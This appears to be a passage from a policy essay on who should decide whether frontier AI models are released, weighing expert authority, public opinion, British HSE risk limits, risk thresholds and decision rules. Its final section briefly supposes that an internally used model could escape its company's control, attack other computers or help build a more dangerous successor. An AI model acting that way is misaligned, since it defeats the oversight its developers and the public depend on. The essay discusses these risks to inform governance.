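The first premise is true of some dangers. A security specialist who has tested a model knows more about its hacking abilities than a random voter does, and experts have predicted AI progress better than the public has. The premise is much less certain for catastrophes, where forecasters have no record of success and disagree enormously.

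The second premise leaves out much of what makes a decision good. In a book on controlling nuclear weapons and again in *Democracy and its critics* (1989), Dahl described "guardians", an elite that would govern because of its superior knowledge and character. He wrote that they would need to know what is good for the public, know how to achieve it, and be willing to pursue it. An evaluator who is skilled at testing models has only part of the knowledge needed to achieve the public good. That skill does not help the evaluator decide how many jobs a medical advance is worth, or guarantee that the evaluator will put the public's interests before an employer's.

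Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, summarises two more of Dahl's objections. The first is that even an elite that knew what was right would not do it unless the people could control that elite. The second is that only the people can say who belongs to such an elite. Shaveko replies that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of. That is surely true, but unequal ability does not remove the need for control. The employees who told Axios they feared their executives would put profit before safety were complaining about the executives' priorities, not their knowledge.

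The third premise relies on hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if asked. Hansson objects that people follow different rules for dealing with risk. Suppose everyone accepts that a model has a 99% chance of bringing large medical benefits and a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Someone who cares about the average outcome may want to release it, while someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome will refuse. Both have used the best available estimate, so the estimate alone is not enough to determine what "people" would want.

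### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund rejects the idea that superior knowledge gives anyone a right to rule. Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a philosophy blog, sets out the view he opposes in three steps: political questions have true answers, some people know those answers better than others, and their knowledge justifies giving them power over the rest. Estlund accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. The blog's example is a dietitian, who may know better than a relative what that person should eat but has no right to control their meals.

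Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that a claim to authority has to be acceptable to people with a wide range of reasonable views. In a 2006 Cato Unbound debate, he argued that giving economists extra votes would fail this test, since reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best.

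The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund on Cato Unbound that "because I know best", when true, is a much better reason than "because there are more of us". He also thought that Estlund's test came close to a circular defence of democracy. Thomas Mulligan argues that the test would rule out every plausible form of government, including democracy, because reasonable people can object to all of them.

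Mulligan's reply may be a serious problem for Estlund's general theory, but deferring to experts on AI would still face a more practical difficulty. *Authority and Expertise* argues that obeying an expert makes sense only if it corrects a weakness in a person's own judgement without creating a very similar problem. Someone who can't judge how likely a catastrophe is may be equally unable to judge whether to believe forecasters who say 20% or those who say 0.12%. Deference is easier to justify on a narrow question, such as whether a model can break into a given kind of computer, because other specialists can repeat the test.

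A democracy can still give experts real power. In *On Bosses*, Estlund says that bosses can be legitimate, but that knowing best is not enough to make them so. Frances Kelsey's knowledge made her good at reviewing thalidomide, but the law gave her the authority to keep it off the market. Legislators could give an AI regulator similar powers, and take them away if it used them badly.

### Can experts estimate the risk and the public decide?

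Many people would have experts estimate how large a risk is and have the public or its representatives decide whether to accept it. Hansson defends a version of this in *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), arguing that experts should investigate facts and options and leave the decisions to others. Elected politicians can consider and bargain over things that are hard to measure, such as social isolation. They also have to consider the chance that the experts are wrong, which for an outsider may be a large part of the danger.

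Evaluators could report that a model has some chance of helping criminals attack a power grid, and representatives could decide whether that chance is too high. This division of work is appealing, but evaluators have to make value judgements before they can write the report.

Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists never have complete proof, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he thought people should be much more certain that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

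Suppose an AI model succeeds at a dangerous laboratory-planning task once in 20 attempts, and an evaluator has to decide whether to report that it "can" do the task. Saying yes may delay a useful product because of a lucky guess, and saying no may lead to the release of a dangerous model. The test result cannot show which error would be worse. OpenAI faced this problem with its preliminary evidence about Astra.

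Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that such choices come up throughout research, not only when scientists announce a conclusion. In one of her examples, a study of whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists examined the same liver slides and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. A pathologist who counts the doubtful growths is more likely to exaggerate the danger, and one who leaves them out is more likely to miss it. AI evaluators make similar choices when they decide how many attempts to give a model and how much help it may have.

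A finding of no harm can also conceal a choice of this kind. Hansson explains that studies of human health can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it is about 10% or more. If 10% of people would get the disease anyway, researchers could miss a rise to 11%. Most proposals set the acceptable risk of death far lower, between one in 100,000 and one in a million. If a chatbot with 500 million users caused a common illness in one of every 100 users, it would harm 5 million people, and a study might not detect it. Researchers who then called the chatbot safe would be treating a lack of proof of harm as sufficient evidence of safety.

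### Can scientists avoid these value judgements?

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let someone else decide what to do about it. An evaluator might report a 30% chance that the model can complete the task reliably.

This would help, since a politician can do more with "30%" than with "no proven risk". But Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports 30% has accepted that 30% is the right figure, and has to decide when there is enough evidence for that. Douglas's pathologists would also have to classify the doubtful growths before anyone could calculate a probability. Hansson adds that people cannot treat everything they believe as merely probable. An engineer checking one part of a machine, for example, has to assume for the time being that the other parts work.

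People are willing to assume less when the stakes are higher. Hansson gives the example of someone who checks a revolver and says that it is empty. If another person then points it at them and asks to pull the trigger, they will reasonably become less certain.

Another reply is that scientists should apply the same strict standard of proof whatever the consequences. Hansson accepts this for textbook science, because people with very different purposes must be able to rely on it. But a government that waited for textbook certainty would ignore many early signs of danger, as the US did for decades with leaded petrol. Hansson therefore wants a separate route from data to policy, in which scientists judge the evidence just as carefully but a decision-maker can act on less of it. This is difficult because a finding in toxicology rests on a great deal of basic biology, and nobody could reassess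 all of that by a different standard.

Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence scientists require, but not to count as evidence, so accepting Rudner's argument doesn't mean that scientists may believe whatever suits them. For example, an evaluator may demand more tests because a pandemic would be terrible, but may not report a failed test as a success for that reason.

The division of work is defensible despite the objection if the public's representatives get involved earlier. They could tell evaluators in advance which mistake they consider worse, and by how much. Evaluators could then publish their raw results and explain how they handled the doubtful cases, so that someone with different priorities could reach a different conclusion. Otherwise the company or the evaluator will choose how cautious to be, and the public will receive a figure that looks purely technical.

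### People whom both signals leave out

National polls leave out people in other countries. Including them would be fairer in principle, but nobody has the authority to hold a world vote on each release or enforce the result. International expert panels, such as the one in the Delphi study, seem more representative because their members come from different countries, but nobody in those countries chose them as representatives.

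Children are also missing, because the American surveys and expert panels include only adults. A ten-year-old in 2026 will be 34 in 2050, the year many of the forecasts cover, and so has more of the future at stake than most respondents. Parents may think of their children when they answer, but pollsters seldom ask them to.

Future generations cannot say whether they accept a risk. Experts can try to consider them, but the usual definitions of a catastrophe count deaths among people alive at the time. By that measure, an event that killed everyone would be only ten times as bad as one that killed a tenth of humanity, even though it would also prevent all later generations from existing. Concern for future people isn't always a reason for delay, since they would benefit from any cures that AI discovers.

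Minorities who suffer a concentrated harm barely affect survey results. Suppose a release would badly hurt 5% of the population. A survey of 2,140 people would include about 107 of them, and even if they all changed their answers, the total would move by only five points. A risk estimate that adds up everyone's gains and losses can also hide them. IHRB compares AI with the trade liberalisation of the 1990s, when national gains obscured heavy losses in particular communities. It wants decision-makers to think about "rights-holders", including the workers who supply AI companies with data.

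These people also find it hard to get redress afterwards. Saeri and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries face enforced safety standards and liability for harm, while AI has few comparable arrangements. This also leaves AI companies under little pressure to be careful. Larger samples of the worst-affected groups would improve a survey, but a right to compensation might help those groups more, because the majority can always outvote them.

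### Russell and Karpf on the companies' authority

AI companies now often accept the risk on everyone's behalf. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in February 2026 that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Fortune (2026) reports. The usual game carries a one-in-six chance of death, which is higher than most experts' estimates for AI. But Russell's complaint about permission doesn't depend on the exact odds, since it would also be wrong to hold a gun with 1,000 chambers to a stranger's head.

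In NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher*, Russell calls it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to allow this race. He thinks the company heads understand the dangers and that world leaders have a responsibility to act together. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he describes a demand that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks) wait until scientists are convinced it is safe and the public broadly accepts it. Russell would make companies prove that their systems are safe and beneficial, but he admits that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft.

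Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) to letting the AI industry shape its own regulation. He accepts that Amodei's call for a slower pace is sincere, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. He also argues that the proposals would require Anthropic's rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does.

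Karpf is especially doubtful about evaluators working inside the companies. Amodei had compared them to banking supervisors, but the government requires those supervisors, and banks that disobey face heavy fines. Karpf expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's accounting fraud.

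Karpf wrote this in September, before Amodei proposed letting the government block releases. That proposal addresses part of the objection, because it would give the evaluators' findings legal force. It does not resolve Karpf's concern about who writes the rules, and an elected legislature would still need advice from people who do not work for the companies.

The objection also applies more to some company decisions than to others. Anthropic can delay its own training without anyone's permission, but it needs some authority beyond its own judgement to limit its rivals' pace or to expose the public to a serious danger. An essay from Publix describes the companies' usual defence, that only they have the knowledge and speed to beat undemocratic competitors, but even if true, this is another version of "because I know best".

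### The case against democratising AI

Doubts about the companies do not automatically justify giving the public a direct role. In a free country, people do not normally vote on whether someone may publish a book or sell new software. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, worries about AI concentrating power but still disputes the complaint that companies aren't building it democratically. That complaint is strongest for models that could seriously harm people who never use them, and weak for a chatbot that suggests recipes.

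Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, goes further in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022). Himmelreich opposes the demand for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, for five reasons:

- AI does not generally need this kind of justification.
- Existing government bodies already do much of the work.
- Taking part uses up time and money, which can create new injustices.
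- Popular participation can overlook moral problems and cause others.
- It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it.

Himmelreich would instead make the government agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

The point about time is persuasive for frequent decisions. Few people could study every new model, and a nurse working nights would probably not be among them. The claim that existing institutions already do the work is less convincing for frontier models in the United States, where no federal law requires a company to get approval before releasing one. Himmelreich's alternative would need an agency with the power to approve or block releases.

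In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) list eight sceptical arguments about democratising AI that they consider misconceptions, though they accept that it may have drawbacks. Wielinga and Buijsman would answer Himmelreich that people deserve to have developers listen to them even when it doesn't improve the technology. That leaves open how people should be heard, but a good public hearing before an agency might satisfy both sides.

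A company's own consultation would be less likely to justify accepting a risk on everyone's behalf. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a scale for judging how far an organisation uses democratic processes to make decisions, which would help to distinguish a binding vote from a request for suggestions. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that companies prefer orderly forms of participation, and that people also need to be able to contest what a company decides. Participants in Meta's forums could recommend rules for chatbots but could not appeal if the company ignored them.

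## What rules could combine the two signals?

Regulators of chemical plants, nuclear reactors and aircraft have used risk estimates to decide what to permit for decades, and some have also considered public opinion. Governments could borrow from their methods, although the risks of frontier AI are much harder to estimate.

### Britain's limits on tolerable risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, sorts risks into three regions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, defines them by a person's chance of dying from the activity in a year:

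| Region | Annual risk of death for a member of the public | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | The operator must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more |

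The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to people who face a risk "in the wider interest of society". Workers, who get a wage in return, have a looser limit of 1 in 1,000. In the tolerable region, an operator normally has to pay for a safety measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, so the rule is designed to favour safety.

HSE has a separate limit for large accidents, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people at one industrial site is intolerable if experts expect it more than once in 5,000 years. This limit came partly from politics, because HSE derived it from the risk posed by the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after safety improvements and a discussion in Parliament.

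HSE says its limits for individuals "rarely bite", because most industries do much better than the limits require and public concern often decides the matter first. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The historical risk from such activities was low, and the government normally reserved licensing for things like explosives and nuclear plants. But a public consultation supported licences for companies running adventure activities, and the government introduced them in 1996. In this system, the public can demand more protection even when the estimated risk is low.

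### The American nuclear safety goals

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its safety goals by comparing reactors with other dangers. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to neighbours' risk of sudden accidental death, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. About one American in 550 dies of cancer each year, so the cancer goal allows roughly two extra deaths a year per million neighbours. Many industry commenters had wanted 1%.

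The goals were not regulations, though they influenced later ones. They also depend on calculations that can change a great deal. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear regulators, describes two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, that have the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, then recalculated and found it only twice as likely. They may simply have corrected mistakes, but a correction that large could determine whether a plant meets a strict limit.

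### Would AI pass the British test?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. By a rough calculation, that gives an average person at least a 0.03% chance of being killed by AI over about four and a half years, or about 1 in 15,000 a year. That minimum is just inside Britain's upper limit but about 67 times the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. If the disaster killed a fifth of humanity, the risk would exceed the upper limit.

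AI does worse against the limit for large accidents. The same forecast implies about a 1 in 1,500 chance each year of an event that kills more than 800 million people, while HSE would not tolerate a 1 in 5,000 chance of one that kills 50.

HSE warns that this limit directly applies only to major industrial sites. The AI forecast also covers every company and model, so it can't show that any single release would break the British rule. Engineers can base their estimates for a chemical plant partly on how often its valves and pumps have failed, whereas a forecast of an AI catastrophe is mostly personal judgement. But an expert who calls 0.3% a small risk is using a looser standard than Britain applies to a chemical plant.

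### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

A risk threshold is a level of estimated risk above which an activity may not go ahead. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare it with two simpler kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Computing power is a very imperfect guide to danger |
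| Capability | A model can give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | The capability may be more or less dangerous than it looks |
| Risk | A model must not raise the chance of a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points | Nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably |

One recommendation is for companies to first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities and safeguards would keep the risk below that level, and then base most decisions on capability tests.

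Suppose, for example, that a government will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that a model helps someone carry out a biological attack. Suppose too that analysts think two groups a year would try to use the model, its safeguards would miss one attempt in ten, and one in 100 of the attempts that got through would succeed. The risk is 2 × 1/10 × 1/100, or 1 in 500 a year, which is 20 times too high. If the company could improve the safeguards so that they missed only one attempt in 200, the risk would fall to the limit. Evaluators could then test whether the safeguards met that rate, which is easier than testing for a catastrophe.

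Choosing the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to see a worrying result and then decide that the risk is acceptable. But it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. In the example, assuming that one attempt in 2,000 would succeed, instead of one in 100, would bring the estimate down to the limit without any improvement in the safeguards. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate outside assessors about each step towards an attack, so that no single person controls the estimate.

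A company could also divide the danger into many categories and keep each one below its limit. American regulators once limited each of three dangers of a rocket launch to about 30 in a million, and later replaced those limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI regulator would similarly need to limit the total risk, or set stricter limits for narrower categories.

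Because estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions without settling them. If an estimate crossed the threshold, for example, the company might have to run more tests or notify a regulator who could veto the release. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the threshold, because setting it requires deciding how to weigh benefits against deaths and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor.

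Companies have been slow to put such rules into practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' policies and found that one developer did not indicate how much risk it would tolerate, with no evidence that it had consulted the public or regulators on the question. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), most thresholds still describe capabilities in words such as "meaningful uplift" (real help towards making a weapon), which regulators can't enforce consistently without numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Without such a list, a company can't do even the simple calculation in the example.

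### What risk would the public accept?

The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. According to the researchers, experts estimate that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher.

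The size of this gap depends on the comparison. Multiplying 1 in 30 million by 4,000 gives 1 in 7,500. That is an enormous risk for one flight, but it's close to an American's chance of dying on the roads in a year, which is about 1 in 8,500. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, so a different unit could make the gap much larger or smaller. People also had little reason to choose a lower standard if a higher one required no sacrifice from them.

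The survey is more useful as evidence about which safeguards people want, because a government can act on that without agreeing on a number. Noetel (2026), one of the researchers, reports that nine in ten Australians said their trust would increase with measures such as mandatory testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

### A simple model of waiting

A limit tells a company when the risk is too high, but not how long to wait for it to fall. As an illustration, imagine that a company decides each month whether to release a finished model or spend another month making it safer. It should wait if:

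fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss from a catastrophe > benefit lost by waiting a month

Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000 units and the benefit of having the model for a month is 5. The numbers are invented, and a unit could be anything that measures both.

| Fall in probability from one more month | Expected loss avoided | Benefit lost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 10 | 5 | Wait |
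| 0.02 percentage points | 2 | 5 | Release |
| 0.01 percentage points | 1 | 5 | Release |

In the last row, the expert estimate from the first decision is ten times smaller, and the company releases the same model instead of waiting. Expert estimates of catastrophe differ by far more than a factor of ten, so two competent advisers could easily give opposite recommendations.

The break-even point is 5 divided by 10,000, or 0.05 percentage points. Experts can help estimate how much safer another month would make the model. They can also estimate parts of the other two inputs, such as how many people a disaster might kill and how many patients a new medicine might save.

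But experts can't determine from the evidence alone how bad a catastrophe is compared with a month of benefits, so the public or its representatives have to decide. They might apply Britain's "grossly disproportionate" test and insist on waiting unless the benefit lost by waiting is more than three times the expected loss avoided. In the second row, three times 2 is 6, which is more than 5, so the company would now have to wait. The factor of three is also an assumption, but people could choose the factor in a deliberative poll.

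The model can give the wrong answer even when all its numbers are right. If a crucial safety test takes three months and reduces the risk by 0.3 percentage points only when it finishes, the first month of testing doesn't reduce the risk at all. A company that considered one month at a time would release its AI system immediately. It should have waited, because the full test would have avoided a loss of 30 at a cost of 15.

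The model also leaves out who gains and who suffers, whether those at risk have had a say, and what competitors in China or elsewhere do in the meantime. It assumes that waiting by itself lowers the risk. Amodei objects to treating AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. A month's delay could be very valuable if developers used it to fix an AI system's faults, but waiting for opinion polls to improve would not make the system safer.

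### Five rules compared

The table applies five possible rules to the four combinations of comfort and risk. "Hold" means delaying the release until something changes.

| Rule | Comfortable public, low risk | Comfortable public, high risk | Uneasy public, low risk | Uneasy public, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow public comfort | Release | Release | Hold | Hold |
| Follow experts | Release | Hold | Release | Hold |
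| Require both | Release | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Experts set a ceiling and the public chooses below it | Release | Hold | Public chooses whether to release, restrict or hold | Hold |
| Vary the rule by harm and reversibility | Release, in stages if hard to undo | Hold if others could suffer or the harm is permanent | Release if mainly willing users are affected, otherwise let the public choose | Hold, except perhaps for small trials with volunteers |

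Following public comfort would allow the release of popular but dangerous models, which would often harm bystanders, and block safe but unpopular ones, denying people their benefits.

Campaigners and companies would both try to influence the comfort score. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, in message tests on 1,063 people, warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and warnings about existential risk had the least. A campaigner who feared extinction would therefore do better to talk about children, and the resulting poll would be a poor measure of what people thought about extinction.

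Governments may have a similar incentive to push public comfort up. In *What the UK Thinks About AI*, written for the Tony Blair Institute, Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) describe low public trust as an obstacle to the British government's plans for AI and growth. They want the government to earn trust with reliable, useful systems and warn that marketing alone won't work. But if releases depended on a comfort score, a minister in a hurry might still choose marketing because it would be cheaper.

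A rule that followed experts would protect people from popular models that testing had shown to be dangerous. It would fail when the experts overlooked a harm, as the committee on leaded petrol did when it studied adult men but not children, and the people missing from the tests would suffer most. It would also impose low-risk models on people who objected for reasons that safety tests don't measure, such as losing their jobs. A company could game the rule by choosing sympathetic experts, narrowing the list of harms or encouraging low estimates.

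### Requiring both

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks) until there is both strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the early signatories. The ban would apply to development, so a company couldn't avoid it by using a superintelligent system only internally.

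Neither condition looks close to being met. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. These researchers may still disagree about the danger, but the Statement puts the burden of proof on developers, so disagreement would keep the ban in place. In the institute's own poll, 64% of US adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe.

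This rule makes sense for a technology that could cause permanent, worldwide harm, because a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken release. It would usually err by holding back something safe, and people who were ill or poor might lose most from the delay. A small group of determined experts could also easily block approval by preventing a consensus, as could a frightening advertising campaign that reduced public support. The Statement doesn't set a number for either condition, so both sides could keep arguing about whether developers had met them.

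The same rule would be much harder to defend if it applied to every new chatbot. Few products have had both scientific consensus and strong public support before they went on sale, and people can refuse a chatbot in a way they can't refuse superintelligence.

### An expert ceiling with public choice below it

Britain's system resembles the fourth rule. HSE treats some risks as too high whatever their benefits, and the public can demand stricter controls below that level, as it did after the deaths in Lyme Bay. For AI, evaluators would estimate whether a model's risk was below the ceiling. Elected representatives would then choose between a full release, a restricted release and a delay, perhaps with advice from a deliberative poll.

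Under the fourth rule, as under the rule requiring both, an uneasy public could block a low-risk model. But experts would only have to estimate that the model's risk was below a limit, not reach a consensus that it was safe. The public could also ask for conditions, such as an independent audit, instead of blocking the model.

Some evidence suggests that people would prefer conditions on deployment. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, who chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative offered. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and voters could choose only from the options it gave them. But the result is consistent with the Quinnipiac University Poll, which found a large majority for independent safety standards.

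The main weakness of this rule is that the public can correct experts who are too relaxed but not experts who are too cautious. If evaluators overestimated the danger of a medical model, patients willing to accept the risk couldn't use the model. A right of appeal and regular reviews of the ceiling would help.

A company could still push its risk estimate just below the ceiling and then advertise to win public support, but it would have to influence both the experts and the public, which is harder than influencing one of them. Experts shouldn't choose the ceiling alone, because that choice depends on values. Ministers made a similar judgement about Canvey Island.

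### Different rules for different harms

A single rule for every model would treat a recipe chatbot like a system that can attack a power grid. HSE already varies its demands, requiring stricter measures when the evidence is uncertain and when harm could be irreversible or affect future generations. Applied to AI, the same idea might look like this:

| Possible harm | Who would suffer | Could the company undo the release? | Suitable rule |
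|---|---|---|---|
| Poor recipes or clumsy writing | Mainly people who chose to use the model | Yes | Let users choose, and monitor complaints |
| Rapid job losses | Workers who may never use the model | Partly, but some careers might not recover | Let elected representatives set the pace and compensation |
| Cyberattacks on hospitals | Patients and staff | It could withdraw the model but not reverse the deaths | Expert ceiling, with public choice below it |
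| Dangerous model weights that anyone can copy | Potentially everyone | No | A very low expert ceiling, plus public approval |

Under this approach, the most common error would be putting a model in the wrong category. Regulators might class an emotionally engaging chatbot with the recipe chatbots, which would harm vulnerable users, or class a harmless model with the cyberweapons, which would delay it needlessly. Companies would argue for the less strict category, so an independent body should make the choice.

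The right category for a model can also change after its release. OpenAI found GPT-4o much harder to withdraw once some users had become attached to it. A regulator would have to recheck a model's category as people came to depend on it or found new uses for it.

These categories make this the most complicated of the five rules, and ordinary people may struggle to see why one model needed public approval and another didn't. But the rule avoids asking the public to vote on harmless products and reserves the strictest requirements for mistakes that nobody could correct.

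### Analysis and deliberation together

Under all five rules, a decision-maker combines the expert estimate and the public's opinion after both are complete. *Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, proposed combining them earlier. In its analytic-deliberative approach, specialists analyse the facts while also discussing with officials and affected people what to study and what the results mean. These discussions can lead to new analysis, which can in turn change the discussion.

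Evaluators of the model that finds security flaws in software, for example, might plan to test it on modern office computers. A hospital manager could point out that many hospitals still run old machines that nobody can update, and the evaluators could add some to the test. If the model then broke into them easily, the group could discuss whether to delay the release until hospitals had protection. A poll taken at the end would not have revealed the problem, because the original test would not have found it.

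HSE used something like this approach to limit workers' exposure to dangerous chemicals. One committee considered the scientific evidence, and another weighed health risks against the cost of reducing them. Both committees included employers, employees and scientists. HSE's governing commission then published the proposed limit for consultation before making a final decision. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* similarly advises officials to combine technical analysis with explicit steps to find out what people are worried about and why.

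The approach can still favour organisations with paid staff, who can attend more meetings than a nurse or a translator can, and a company could prolong the discussion to delay a rule it disliked. Like a deliberative poll, the approach is too slow to repeat for every model, so a group would have to set conditions for a class of models and meet again when evaluators found something the conditions didn't cover.

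### Can the labour market keep up?

Someone who fears losing a job may care little about either a comfort score or a forecast of catastrophe. The Argentine economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati suggests another signal, how quickly the labour market can adjust. According to The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?*, he argues that two economies could end up with the same technology but very different amounts of permanent damage. The damage is smaller if firms adopt AI "at a pace the labour market can absorb".

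The speed of displacement matters even if the eventual total is the same. If, hypothetically, AI displaces 40,000 office workers a month and 25,000 find comparable work, the number still looking grows by 15,000 a month and reaches 180,000 after a year. If AI displaced the same people at 25,000 a month, new jobs could keep up, and far fewer people would spend months or years without suitable work.

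History offers some support for this. The share of British workers in farming and mining fell from more than 14% in 1920 to almost 1% in 2016. In many industries that shrank slowly, older workers retired and young people chose other jobs. Chinese competition hit American textile workers much faster, and many of them lived in places with little other work.

A government could track how long displaced workers take to find new jobs and how much pay they lose. These figures measure actual hardship, so they are harder to change with advertising than a comfort score. But they arrive only after people have lost their jobs, and it is often unclear whether AI was the cause. A profession could also exaggerate how hard adjustment would be to keep AI out.

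Release dates are a clumsy way to control this kind of harm, because call centres might adopt a model within weeks while hospitals took years, and firms could keep finding new uses for models already on sale. Governments can also increase the labour market's capacity to adjust through better unemployment benefits and training, which would let AI spread faster with less damage. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) propose a British regulator for the most advanced AI but expect regulators to have only a limited, though important, role if AI disrupts labour markets. Adjustment capacity is therefore a better guide to employment policy and the pace of adoption than to whether one model is safe to release.

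### Models that the public never sees

Rules about release dates don't cover a model that a company uses only internally. People can't say whether they are comfortable with a system they haven't heard of, and no outside user can report its faults. The model could still escape the company's control, attack other computers or help build a more dangerous successor.

In the waiting model, suppose a month of safety work would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points if nobody used the AI model in the meantime, but half of that reduction depends on stopping internal use. If a company delays the release while its staff keep using the model, it gets only the other half, and the public goes without the model while still facing much of the danger. The expected loss avoided falls from 10 to 5, which equals the benefit lost by waiting, so the delay has no net benefit.

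Decisions about these models have to rely more on experts, and the checks have to cover training and internal use, as they would under Amodei's proposed legislation.

The public can still help set the conditions in advance. A deliberative poll could ask whether a company should be allowed to use a model that its evaluators can't reliably contain, or to let a model design its successor without human involvement. Participants could answer without knowing the model's name or any commercial secrets.
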